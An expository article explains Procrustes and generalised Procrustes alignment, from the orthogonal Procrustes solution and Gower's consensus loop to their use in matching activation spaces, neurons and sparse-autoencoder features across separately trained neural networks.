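# Procrustes alignment of neural network features without known correspondence

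## Neurons, features and correspondence between networks

Procrustes alignment compares two sets of points by moving one, mainly by rotation, until it lies as close as possible to the other. Generalised Procrustes analysis (GPA) aligns several sets at once by rotating each onto a common average. Researchers use these methods to find out whether separately trained artificial neural networks have arrived at the same internal organisation. The methods need a correspondence, which specifies which point in one set goes with which point in the other. For two networks, part of that correspondence is usually missing because nobody knows which units in the two networks do the same job.

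A network consists of layers of units called neurons. For each input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, every neuron produces a number called its activation. It does this by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and usually applying a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights, starting from random values that depend on a number called the seed. Networks that differ only in their seed end up with different weights but often perform almost equally well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from four seeds, whose accuracies all fell between 58.65% and 58.84%.

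### The activation matrix and its two readings

To compare two networks, a researcher runs both on the same n inputs and writes down the activations of one layer in each. The result for each network is an activation matrix Y, a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. This is the standard starting point in the survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. A small example has three inputs and two neurons:

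| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 5 | 0 |
| dog | 10 | 5 |
| car | 10 | 0 |

The rows of the table give the three inputs as points in a plane whose two axes are the neurons. The columns give the two neurons as points in a three-dimensional space whose axes are the inputs, at (5, 10, 10) and (0, 5, 0). A column is also the neuron's tuning curve, meaning its responses across all inputs. The term comes from neuroscience, where Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular angles.

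*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) compares two readings of the activation table. In the row reading, each point is a stimulus and each axis is a neuron, and the column reading swaps them. Both networks saw the same stimuli, so we know which stimuli correspond but not which neurons do. "The method needs matched points" therefore means that it needs matched stimuli in the row reading and matched neurons in the column reading.

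### Why neuron 17 has no fixed partner

It would be convenient if neuron 17 in one network corresponded to neuron 17 in the other. There is no reason why it should, and the proof is short. Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂η(W₁x), where W₁ holds the weights into the hidden neurons, W₂ the weights out of them, and η is a function applied to each neuron separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the neurons. Reorder the rows of W₁ by P and the columns of W₂ to match. The new network computes

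W₂Pᵀη(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPη(W₁x) = W₂η(W₁x).

The first step holds because η applies to each neuron separately, so reordering the neurons before or after η gives the same result. The second holds because PᵀP is the identity. The renumbered network therefore gives the same output as the original on every input.

Training reaches every numbering of the hidden neurons equally often, because the usual random starting weights have the same distribution for every hidden neuron and gradient-based training treats the neurons alike (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, 2026). The random seed decides which neuron gets which role. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equally likely orderings. In *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) showed this in a network with two hidden neurons. When they plotted the output weights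 from 10,000 saved copies of the network, the main cluster appeared twice, once for each way of numbering the pair.

One can build networks in which the numbering of neurons is meaningful, for instance by freezing some weights at random constants that differ from neuron to neuron. Even then, Bürgin and colleagues find that the same roles do not always end up in the same-numbered neurons. Real inputs vary in relatively few dimensions, so a neuron cut off from one part of the input can often recover what it needs from other, correlated parts.

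Networks trained from different seeds differ by more than the numbering of their neurons, since most neurons in one have no exact twin in the other. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, correlated every pair of neurons across five language models trained from different seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently activate on the same inputs as a neuron in another model. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, got a similar figure with five small models. They counted a neuron as matched if its best correlation with a neuron in the other model was at least 0.5 higher than its best correlation in a randomly rotated copy of that model's layer. Late in training, 5.7% of neurons passed this test. The share depends a good deal on the cut-off (11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6), but most neurons were unmatched at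 every cut-off they tried.

Li and colleagues had already suggested one reason in 2015. Two networks may represent the same features with different numbers of units. If one has six units for human faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching pairs one of the six with an almost unrelated unit. On this view, the networks represent the same information about faces, but individual neurons are the wrong thing to match.

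### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The usual alternative is the feature, a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a satisfactory definition is hard to find, but they lean towards defining a feature as any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. That definition assumes that features recur across networks, which is part of what alignment studies are meant to establish.

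A feature can be modelled as a direction in activation space, and the activations as a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. This can be written as Y = ZA, where Y holds the activations, following the notation of *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025). Z holds the feature values, with a row for each input and a column for each of F features. A has a row for each feature, giving its direction, and a column for each of N neurons, giving how strongly each feature drives that neuron. Two networks can share Z but have different A, so their neurons may match poorly even though their features agree.

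A neuron is polysemantic if its column in A mixes several unrelated features. For example, it might respond to both cats and cars. This can happen in two ways. First, if two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both feature directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features. The feature directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost, as Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Second, a network may represent more features than it has neurons. A space of N dimensions has at most N mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

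Shi and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Three feature directions of length 1 lie in a plane, 120° apart, so each pair has inner product −½. If a single feature is active with value t, projecting onto the three directions gives t for that feature and −t/2 for each of the others. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the features exactly. If all three features are active with the same value, they cancel to zero, as if no feature were active. The arrangement works as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

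The matrix K = AAᵀ contains the inner products between feature directions, and it separates the two causes of polysemantic neurons. A rotation Q changes A to AQ but does not change K, since AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ. With crowding, some off-diagonal entries of K must be nonzero.

Whether a single neuron is worth studying also depends on the part of the network. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for axes that the architecture makes special, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate. The residual stream of a transformer (the running sum that each block of a language model reads from and adds to) has no such axes, so only directions can be matched there. One could rotate the stream, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have the same model.

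The common tool for finding these directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller model trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large set. For the activations y on one input it computes

f(y) = σ(yWₑ + bₑ), ŷ = f(y)W_d + b_d.

The first equation, the encoder, turns y into a long list of numbers, one for each learned unit, or latent. Most of these numbers are zero, because the nonlinear function σ sets weak latents to zero. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each latent's activation by its decoder direction, a row of W_d, and adds the results. Training brings ŷ close to y while keeping the number of active latents small. The decoder directions, together called a dictionary, are candidate estimates of the rows of A.

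SAE latents are only candidate features. Shi and colleagues keep the word "latent" because it has not yet been shown that latents are the network's own features, and the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. SAEs also don't remove the numbering problem. The order of the units in an SAE's hidden layer is arbitrary, so latent 17 in one dictionary need not correspond to latent 17 in another, just as with neurons. A latent may also have several narrower counterparts in the other dictionary, or none.

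### Three kinds of map between networks

Saying that two networks "match" is only informative once one has said what kind of map is allowed to carry one onto the other. Three kinds come up constantly. A permutation, Y → YP, reorders the neurons. An orthogonal map, Y → YQ with QᵀQ equal to the identity, rotates or reflects the space. An invertible linear map, Y → YM, may also stretch and shear it, provided another matrix can undo the change. Here is what each does to the table of three inputs and two neurons, with Q a rotation by about 53° and M a map that adds the first column to the second:

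| | Original | Permutation | Orthogonal map | Invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 3, 4 | 5, 5 |
| dog | 10, 5 | 5, 10 | 2, 11 | 10, 15 |
| car | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |
| distance cat–dog | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 11.2 |
| distance cat–car | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7.1 |
| distance dog–car | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The permutation keeps both tuning curves and only renumbers the neurons. In the original, neuron 2 responds only to the dog, so it could be called a dog neuron. After the rotation, both neurons respond to every input and neither is a dog neuron, although all distances between inputs are unchanged. The linear map also changes the distances. The car was equally far from the cat and the dog, and now it is closer to the dog. Subtracting the first column from the second still recovers the original, so no information is lost.

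Every permutation is an orthogonal map and every orthogonal map is an invertible linear map, so a match under a stricter kind of map is also a match under the looser kinds, but not the reverse. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the choice of map is part of a researcher's claim, since it determines which differences count as only changes of description. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) chooses orthogonal maps as a middle ground that removes differences in rotation and preserves distances.

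Researchers disagree about this choice. Klabunde and colleagues recount an argument for allowing invertible linear maps, which is that a linear layer directly afterwards could undo any such map without changing the network's behaviour. The objection is that this makes matching too easy, because any two activation matrices of full rank count as equivalent when there are more neurons than inputs. Training also treats stretched and unstretched versions of a layer differently.

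Theory gives some support to the looser view, at least for language models. For the class of models it studies, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) relies on a theorem that two models with the same output probabilities have representations related by an invertible linear map. The theorem does not guarantee that this map is a rotation, so whether a rotation relates two language models has to be tested by experiment.

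### What a match would be good for

Interpretability researchers put a great deal of work into individual models. They label neurons and latents, and fit probes (directions used to detect whether some property is present) and steering vectors (directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations). Much of this work currently has to be redone for every new model. If neurons or features could be matched reliably between models, a label or finding from one model could at least serve as a first guess about the next.

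Directions do carry over to a useful extent. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used neutral text to fit linear maps between three language models from different families, whose activation spaces differ in both dimension and axes. Probes transferred through these maps kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Steering directions kept less in 11 of 12 pairs of models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved a whole SAE from a small model to a larger one. The transferred SAE was not good enough to use without further training, but starting from it cut the computation needed to reach a high standard of reconstruction by 30–50%.

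*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) represents each word in a language model by the direction that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation between models, fitted on 6,000 words and tested on 300 others, recovered 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map.

All of these studies fitted the map on items whose correspondence was already known. Sadeghi and Becker and Chen and colleagues ran both models on the same text, and Murphy and Brostow could match "elephant" in one vocabulary to "elephant" in the other.

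### Three problems

"Alignment without known correspondence" can refer to three different problems, depending on what the researcher already knows.

When two networks receive the same inputs, the rows of their activation matrices Y_a and Y_b correspond even though the axes do not. Procrustes alignment matches the two activation spaces as a whole by finding the orthogonal map Q that makes Y_aQ as close as possible to Y_b. This does not require knowing which neurons correspond, and Q generally does not identify them, because it can map one neuron to a mixture of all the neurons in the other network. GPA extends this method to many networks.

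If the inputs are still shared but the researcher wants to match individual neurons or latents, the column reading applies. Each neuron is an unlabelled point whose coordinates are its responses to the inputs, and these coordinates mean the same thing in both networks. The task is to find the permutation P that makes Y_aP as close as possible to Y_b. The formula is almost the same as before, but far fewer maps are allowed, and the result is a list of pairs.

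Alignment is hardest when there are no shared inputs and no known partners. For example, a researcher might have two SAE dictionaries, D_a and D_b, with one decoder direction per row, but no activations. Both the row order and the orientation of the space are then unknown, so the task is to find a permutation P and an orthogonal matrix Q together such that PD_aQ is close to D_b. Either would be easy to find given the other. Without either, the researcher can use only the geometry within each dictionary, such as which directions are close together.

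## Generalised Procrustes analysis and the correspondence it requires

Procrustes methods come from psychometrics, the statistics of psychological measurement. They are named after an innkeeper in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their limbs to make them fit the bed. The statistical methods only shift, resize and rotate a set of points, called a configuration, so its shape stays the same. The calculation is short and shows where the correspondence between points is used.

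### Fitting one configuration to another

Two configurations can be written as tables X and Y, with one row per point and one column per axis. Row i of X and row i of Y describe the same thing. The method allows three transformations. A translation adds the same vector to every row, scaling multiplies every entry by the same positive number, and a rotation multiplies the table by an orthogonal matrix Q. Q may also reflect the configuration unless reflections are ruled out.

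Translation comes first because it is the easiest. The fit is always best when the two centroids (the average positions of the points) coincide, so we subtract the column means from both tables and can then ignore translation.

Next comes the rotation. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the Q that minimises ||XQ − Y||², the sum of squared distances between each point of X, after rotation, and its counterpart in Y. Green published a solution in 1952 that worked only if the columns of each table were linearly independent. Schönemann (1966), in *A Generalized Solution of the Orthogonal Procrustes Problem*, removed that restriction. Expanding the square gives

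||XQ − Y||² = ||X||² + ||Y||² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so the task is to make tr(QᵀXᵀY) as large as possible. Take the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, in which U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with entries σ₁, σ₂, … that are never negative. Matrices inside a trace can move from the front to the back, so

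tr(QᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(VᵀQᵀUΣ) = h₁₁σ₁ + h₂₂σ₂ + …, with H = VᵀQᵀU.

H is a product of orthogonal matrices and therefore orthogonal itself, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix is greater than 1. The sum can't exceed σ₁ + σ₂ + …, and it reaches that value when H is the identity, which means

Q = UVᵀ.

Schönemann derived this result with Lagrange multipliers. The shorter argument used here needs no calculus and is close to the one Ten Berge (1977) gave in *Orthogonal Procrustes Rotation for Two or More Matrices*. The squared residual is ||X||² + ||Y||² − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …), as in MathWorld's *Orthogonal Procrustes Problem*.

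The correspondence affects the alignment through the product XᵀY. Each entry of this product is the sum, over all rows, of one coordinate of the point in X times one coordinate of the point in the same row of Y. Reordering the rows of Y alone pairs different points, so the singular values of the product generally change.

Changing the axes of Y does not cause this problem. If R is orthogonal, replacing Y by YR changes XᵀY from UΣVᵀ to UΣ(VᵀR). The singular values stay the same, the best map becomes QR instead of Q, and the residual is unchanged. R could be a permutation of the columns, so column 1 of X need not correspond to column 1 of Y.

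The solution is unique only if every singular value is positive. In Schönemann's example, X has four points on the horizontal axis, and their corresponding points in Y lie on a line at 45°. Rotating X by 45° gives the best fit, but reflecting the rotated points across the line fits equally well, because they have no extent perpendicular to it. The data determine the rotation only in directions in which both configurations vary.

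### Three points, with and without their labels

Here is an example small enough to check by hand. Y is X turned anticlockwise by 90°.

| Point | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

Both configurations are already centred at the origin, and the squared entries of each sum to 10. The product XᵀY has rows (−2, 8) and (−2, 2). Its singular values are 5 + √13 and 5 − √13, or about 8.61 and 1.39, which sum to 10. The squared residual is therefore 10 + 10 − 2 × 10 = 0, and the formula for Q gives the quarter turn.

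Shifting the rows of Y by one place pairs point 1 of X with point 2 of Y, point 2 with point 3, and point 3 with point 1. A plot of Y's three unlabelled points does not change. But XᵀY now has rows (−2, −4) and (1, −4), and its singular values sum to √61, about 7.81. The best rotation, about 140° clockwise, leaves a squared residual of 20 − 15.62 = 4.38.

Three points allow six pairings in all:

| Points of Y paired with points 1, 2, 3 of X | Best orthogonal map | Squared residual |
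|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | rotation | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | reflection | 0.30 |
| 2, 1, 3 | reflection | 2.91 |
| 2, 3, 1 | rotation | 4.38 |
| 3, 1, 2 | rotation | 4.38 |
| 1, 3, 2 | reflection | 5.58 |

The pairing in the second row mismatches two of the three points and still fits almost perfectly. The triangle has two sides of similar length (about 2.24 and 2.83), so it nearly coincides with its own mirror image. Forbidding reflections raises the residual for this pairing to 6. When a configuration is close to symmetrical, a small residual is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right.

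Finding the pairing and the rotation together is a separate and much harder problem than finding the rotation for a known pairing. *High-Dimensional Procrustes Matching via Tree Counts* (2026) contrasts it with the known-pairing problem, which Schönemann solved in closed form. Trying every pairing is feasible for two sets of three points, but two sets of 20 points can be paired in more than two quintillion ways.

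The shifted pairing also shows why scaling is awkward. Once Q is known, the least-squares factor for fitting X to Y is tr(QᵀXᵀY)/||X||², which here is 7.81/10, or about 0.78. The factor for fitting Y to X is also 0.78, rather than the inverse, 1.28. Least squares shrinks whichever configuration one moves, because shrinking a badly fitting configuration reduces the errors. The relative scale therefore depends on which configuration one treats as fixed, and that choice is even more arbitrary with more than two configurations.

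### Several configurations and their average

Gower (1975), in *Generalized Procrustes Analysis*, solved this by fitting every configuration to a common average instead of to one another. Suppose there are m configurations X₁, …, X_m, already centred, and give each its own orthogonal matrix Qᵢ and scale factor sᵢ. Their average after these moves is

G = (s₁X₁Q₁ + … + s_mX_mQ_m)/m.

GPA chooses the rotations and scales that minimise the sum of ||sᵢXᵢQᵢ − G||² over all configurations, which brings each point close to the average position of its counterparts. This is the same as minimising the squared distances between all pairs of configurations, so no configuration has a special role. The scale factors need a constraint, because shrinking every configuration to zero would give a perfect fit. Gower kept the total squared size of the configurations fixed.

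He called G the consensus configuration. Nobody knows G in advance, and the best rotations depend on it, so Gower's procedure alternates between the two:

1. Centre every configuration, and rescale them all by one common factor.
2. Take the first configuration as a provisional average. Rotate the second to fit it and average the two, rotate the third to fit that average, and continue until all are in.
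3. Hold the average fixed and rotate each configuration to it with Schönemann's formula.
4. Recompute the average. If scale factors are wanted, adjust them and average again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the residual falls by less than a set tolerance, which was 0.0001 in Gower's program.

In Gower's example, three judges scored nine beef carcasses on seven characteristics. Each judge's scores formed a configuration of nine points, one per carcass. About 70% of the variation in the scores came from differences between the judges' average marks, and translation removed it before any rotation. Gower then rescaled the remaining variation to total 3. Rotation alone reduced the residual to 0.657, and adding scale factors reduced it to 0.599, so the consensus accounted for about 80% of the variation left after translation. Judge 1 was furthest from the consensus, and the judges disagreed most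 about carcass 5.

Gower later came to dislike his own term "consensus". In *The Interpretation of Generalized Procrustes Analysis and Allied Methods*, Dijksterhuis and Gower (1992) call it somewhat unfortunate, because G is only an average and may conceal a wide range of views. They prefer "group average". They consider scaling justified only if differences in size reflect something about the judges, for example that one of them uses a narrower range of marks, and write that scaling merely to improve the fit is "to be deplored". Ten Berge had already found a mistake in the scaling step of Gower's procedure and replaced the step-by-step adjustment of the scale factors with a direct formula.

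### Why the loop can miss the best fit

Each step of the loop has an exact solution. Schönemann's formula gives the best rotations for the current average, and the best G is then the plain average of the rotated configurations. Neither step can raise the residual, which cannot fall below zero, so the residual must approach a limit. Gower pointed out that this doesn't prove the procedure converges, though in his experience it did. Nor does it prove that the procedure ends at the best possible fit. The loop stops when no single configuration can be rotated closer to the current average, but a better fit may require rotating several together.

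A example on a line shows how this happens. The only orthogonal maps there leave a configuration unchanged or flip it. Take six configurations of three points each, three with coordinates (1, −1, 0) and three with coordinates (0, 1, −1). Their average is (½, 0, −½). All six are closer to this average than their mirror images are, so a loop that starts here stops at once, with a squared residual of 9. Flipping all three configurations of the second kind would change the average to (½, −1, ½) and lower the residual to 3, but flipping just one of them would raise the residual to 9.67. The loop can't get from 9 to 3 because it flips a configuration only if that brings it closer to the current average.

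Gower's step 2 avoids this trap by fitting the configurations one after another before the loop begins. No known efficient method avoids every trap. Ling (2021), in *Near-Optimal Bounds for Generalized Orthogonal Procrustes Problem via Generalized Power Method*, notes that finding the best fit is NP-hard in general, and that the loop may get stuck at a local optimum or some other fixed point. He also proved that the loop reaches the global optimum if the configurations are rotated copies of one underlying shape plus a small enough amount of random noise, and the starting rotations come from a singular value decomposition of all the configurations stacked together.

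Results on real data suggest that the problem is often mild. Ten Berge proposed rotating each configuration to the sum of all the others and using its new position immediately, which rules out some of the bad stopping points (though not the one in the example with six configurations). He reports a comparison by Haven on 52 sets of matrices, in which this version always did at least as well as the older loop that Gower had adopted. The agreement it reached was never more than 4% below an upper bound for any set of rotations. This was a small test from 1976, and its results may not apply to every kind of data. A simple precaution is to run the loop from several starting points and keep the best result.

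Gower also warned that rotation might introduce spurious similarities, which is another way a good fit can mislead. In *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, Yin and Ling (2026) showed how this happens when pure noise is rotated to fit a fixed template and then averaged. In expectation, the average has the same principal directions as the template, even though the data contained no information about it. The simplest case is again on the line. If each random configuration is flipped whichever way agrees better with the template, none of them disagrees with it, so their average resembles it. Without the flips, the average would tend to zero. Collecting more data makes the false resemblance more stable.

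The theorem does not apply directly to GPA, which computes its own template, but GPA fits rotations to noise in the same way. Yin and Ling's model assumes that the correspondence between points is known, so this can happen even when the labels are correct. An analyst who finds a strong consensus should therefore compare it with the consensus GPA produces after the rows of each table are shuffled at random.

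### Matched points and unmatched axes

GPA requires a fixed correspondence between points. Gower assumes from the outset that the points numbered j in all the configurations "refer to the same jth entity". His examples are the same samples measured on different variables, or the same stimuli as different people perceive them. GPA is sometimes said to work without a fixed correspondence because of how people use it, as the study of taste shows most clearly.

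In free-choice profiling, each taster scores the same products using their own list of descriptive words. *Biplots of free-choice profile data in generalized orthogonal Procrustes analysis* (Arnold, Gower and colleagues, 2007) analyses a study of this kind with eight varieties of port. If one taster scores the ports for "fruity" and "sharp", and another for "jam", "acid" and "wood", the first table has eight rows and two columns, and the second has eight rows and three. The analyst doesn't have to decide whether "fruity" means the same as "jam". The analyst adds a column of zeros to the first table, which doesn't change the distances between ports, and GPA rotates both tables to a common average. The rotation may well turn "fruity" into a mixture of "jam" and "wood".

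So GPA doesn't need a correspondence between the tasters' words, but it does need one between the ports. Both tasters have to try the same eight ports, and the analyst has to know which port was in each glass. If someone mixed up the second taster's glasses, the calculation would still produce an average, but each point in it would be the average of two different wines.

Dijksterhuis and Gower also call it essential that everyone reports on the same objects, though people need not record the same properties or even the same number of them. In some ways, they think, GPA is best suited to data in which the properties differ. They defend the columns of zeros against critics who found them suspicious, but caution that a taster who uses more words gets a larger configuration for no good reason. To correct for this, they divide each table by the square root of its number of properties. A modified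 version of the method can give zero weight to objects that one person missed, but the analyst still has to know which objects are missing.

Dijksterhuis and Gower imagine one person who scores ten objects from 1 to 10 and another who scores the same objects from 10 to 1. The distances between objects are identical in the two tables of scores, and a reflection lays one table exactly on the other. The two people may have had the same impressions and labelled the scale in opposite directions, or they may have had opposite impressions. Because GPA doesn't require matched axes, it fits the tables perfectly in both cases, and we can't conclude from the fit that the axes meant the same thing.

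In biology the points are landmarks, such as the corner of the eye or the tip of the nose, which anatomists can identify on every specimen. They record the landmarks in the same order each time, and GPA then removes differences in position, size and orientation, leaving only differences in shape. The axes do not matter, since they depend on how the specimen lay when it was measured. *Learning the Geometry of Data* (2026), a review of shape analysis, treats landmarking, which supplies the reference points for comparison, as a separate step from alignment. Software can now place some landmarks, for instance by transferring them from one mouse skull to another, but the correspondence still comes from landmarking rather than from GPA.

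The closest thing to an exception is the semilandmark, a point on a smooth curve where no anatomical feature marks an exact spot. Programs can slide semilandmarks along the curve to improve the comparison between specimens. Sliding adjusts the correspondence slightly, but it never changes the order of the semilandmarks, and the fifth on one skull is always matched with the fifth on every other skull.

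Brain recordings can be aligned in the same way. In *Visualizing Representational Dynamics with Multidimensional Scaling Alignment*, Lin, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2019) used GPA to align successive moments of activity in the visual cortex of two monkeys viewing 100 images. Each moment gave a configuration with one point per image, and the image labels supplied the correspondence. Lin and colleagues allowed rotation and reflection but not scaling, because the size of the configuration showed how far the responses to different images had spread apart.

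GPA requires every configuration to list the same points in the same order, and no step of the loop changes that order. The axes may differ in meaning, orientation and number from one configuration to the next. Methods that also search for the order are distinct from GPA. *Toward bilipshiz geometric models* (2025) uses separate names for the two cases, "Procrustes Matching" when the correspondences are unknown and the classical Procrustes metric when they are known.

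## Aligning whole activation spaces through shared inputs

When several networks receive the same photographs, the photographs serve as the landmarks. The neurons are like the tasters' words, so GPA does not need to pair them across networks.

### The shared response model

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, aligned artificial networks with the shared response model, a method neuroscientists had used to align brain scans from different people through shared stimuli. They trained ten small convolutional networks and ten ResNet18s (a deeper design) on each of two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, making 40 image classifiers in all. Given each network's activations Yᵢ, the method fits one table S common to all the networks and a matrix Wᵢ for each network, with perpendicular columns of length 1, to minimise the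 sum of ||Yᵢ − SWᵢᵀ||². If S has as many columns as the networks have neurons, each Wᵢ is orthogonal. Multiplying by Wᵢ then changes no lengths, so the sum equals that of ||YᵢWᵢ − S||², which is GPA without scale factors. If S has fewer columns, the model also drops whatever doesn't fit into the shared dimensions.

Lu and colleagues fitted the maps on some images and tested them on others. In the last hidden layer of the convolutional networks, the shared table accounted for 91% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CIFAR-100. It accounted for less in the early layers and in the ResNets, so a rotation only partly described the differences between networks in those cases.

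They also proved that a perfect fit, in which two activation matrices are rotations or reflections of one shared table, is possible exactly when Y_aY_aᵀ = Y_bY_bᵀ, meaning that the inner products between inputs are the same in both networks. If Y_b = Y_aQ for an orthogonal matrix Q, then Y_bY_bᵀ = Y_aQQᵀY_aᵀ = Y_aY_aᵀ. Conversely, the inner products fix every length and angle, so two sets of points that share them can differ only by a rotation or reflection. The rows and columns of YYᵀ correspond to inputs, not neurons.

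### From activations to a common space

Recent studies use GPA itself. Researchers first run every network on the same inputs, record one layer of each, and centre each activation matrix. Some also rescale the matrices to the same overall magnitude, since a network with large activations would otherwise dominate the average.

A rotation also needs every matrix to have the same number of columns, and networks differ in width. We can pad the narrower matrices with columns of zeros until they are as wide as the widest, or use principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces a network's neurons with a smaller number of perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most. Padding loses no information, but PCA can lose a lot. In *MOSAIC* (2026), Chanda and Madiraju aligned models that analyse microscope images of tissue in a shared space of 64 dimensions. After GPA, an image kept only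 about 74% of its nearest neighbours. A rotation preserves all distances, so the loss must come from the earlier steps, chiefly the cut to 64 dimensions. Discarding directions can still help if they are mostly noise. In one test of matching images, text and speech in *Multi-way Representation Alignment* (2026), Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues got 53.7% of matches right with PCA and 48.3% with padding.

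The loop from the previous section then finds one orthogonal matrix Qᵢ per network and the consensus G. After centring, n inputs span at most n − 1 dimensions, so 600 sentences determine each network's map on at most 599 dimensions of an activation space that may have 4,096. In the other directions the map is arbitrary, or zero if the researcher drops them. This is one reason to judge a fit on inputs that weren't used to compute it.

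To translate an activation vector y from network a to network b, one rotates it into the consensus and back out again:

y → yQ_aQ_bᵀ,

after subtracting the mean of network a, and before adding the mean of network b. Q_bᵀ undoes Q_b because Q_b is orthogonal.

### Chains of models

Translations built this way agree with one another. Going from a to b and then from b to c gives

Q_aQ_bᵀQ_bQ_cᵀ = Q_aQ_cᵀ,

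which is the direct translation from a to c. The middle network drops out, so every route between two networks gives the same result, and a round trip returns each vector to where it started.

Rotations fitted separately for each pair have no such guarantee. For example, three networks with one neuron each might have centred activations of (2, −1, −1), (1, 1, −2) and (−1, 2, −1) on the same three inputs. The only choice for each pair is whether to flip the sign. The inner product is 3 for the first and second neurons and for the second and third, so the best map for each of these pairs keeps the sign. But the first and third have inner product −3, so the best direct map between them flips the sign, while mapping through the second network keeps it. GPA gives each network a single sign, so at least one pair must have the worse of its two possible fits.

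The same trade-off holds in general. On the inputs used for fitting, a consensus cannot bring two networks closer than a rotation fitted to that pair alone. Any accuracy advantage of GPA can therefore appear only on new inputs.

The practical effect of this inconsistency varies. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between language models through an intermediate model, fitting the two rotations on separate sets of 600 sentences. Depending on the task, the median chain kept 95.7–99.9% of the above-chance performance of a direct rotation, but the worst kept 47.1%. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, found that rotations between independently trained image-and-text models remain consistent when composed. Permutations of neurons can be less consistent. *Model Merging* (2026) describes how a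 cycle of pairwise matchings can turn a network's weights into a different solution, whereas matchings through a common reference return the original network exactly.

GPA's consensus also reduces the number of maps needed to align m networks from m(m − 1)/2 with pairwise fitting to m, even when each pairwise rotation is inverted to map in the other direction. For 20 networks, GPA needs 20 maps and pairwise fitting needs 190.

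### Weak links and new arrivals

Achara and colleagues tested whether other models could improve the translation between two models that matched poorly. They trained a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) on CIFAR-100, with 85% of the training images replaced by black-and-white edge drawings. To measure the match, they trained a linear classifier on one model's activations and applied it to the other model's translated activations, a form of model stitching. They tested on ordinary photographs.

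They then added models with undamaged images to the consensus and refitted it. The accuracy between the original two models rose steadily as the set grew. A plausible reason is that the consensus averages many cleaner versions of each input, so the orientation of a model with damaged images can be estimated more reliably from that average than from another such model.

A second experiment, without undamaged models to help, is harder to interpret because GPA and a direct Procrustes fit gave different accuracies when they should have agreed. When half the images were edge drawings, GPA reached an accuracy of 0.719 and the direct fit 0.699; at three quarters, the figures were 0.670 and 0.630. When all the images were edge drawings, both methods fell to about 0.04. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives an identity showing that the GPA residual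 for two networks is half the ordinary Procrustes residual, so the same rotation minimises both. The differences in accuracy therefore probably come from details of the calculation, such as directions that the data leave undetermined.

GPA also depends on correctly matched inputs. When Achara and colleagues corrupted the pairing for five of ten encoders (networks that turn images, text or speech into vectors), retrieval through GPA fell from 0.266 when 25% of the pairs were corrupted to 0.041 when 90% were.

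Adding a network to an existing consensus only requires fitting one new rotation to G. G stays fixed, so the old translations don't change. Achara and colleagues began with ten image models and added ten more, one at a time, using 2,500 CIFAR-100 images. Across the stages they checked, accuracy was on average only 0.002 lower than if they had refitted the whole consensus each time. With all 20 models, average accuracy between models was 0.626. The original ten were already varied, though, and a consensus built from a few similar models might not work as well for new ones.

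### Why clustering stays the same

Achara and colleagues also tested whether alignment makes meaningful groups easier to find. They ran ten language models on MASSIVE, a collection of short requests to a voice assistant labelled with 60 intents, such as setting an alarm. For each model, they used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, and compared the groups with the labels. They scored the match with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is about 0 for random groups and 1 for a perfect match. The average ARI was 0.198 both before and after GPA.

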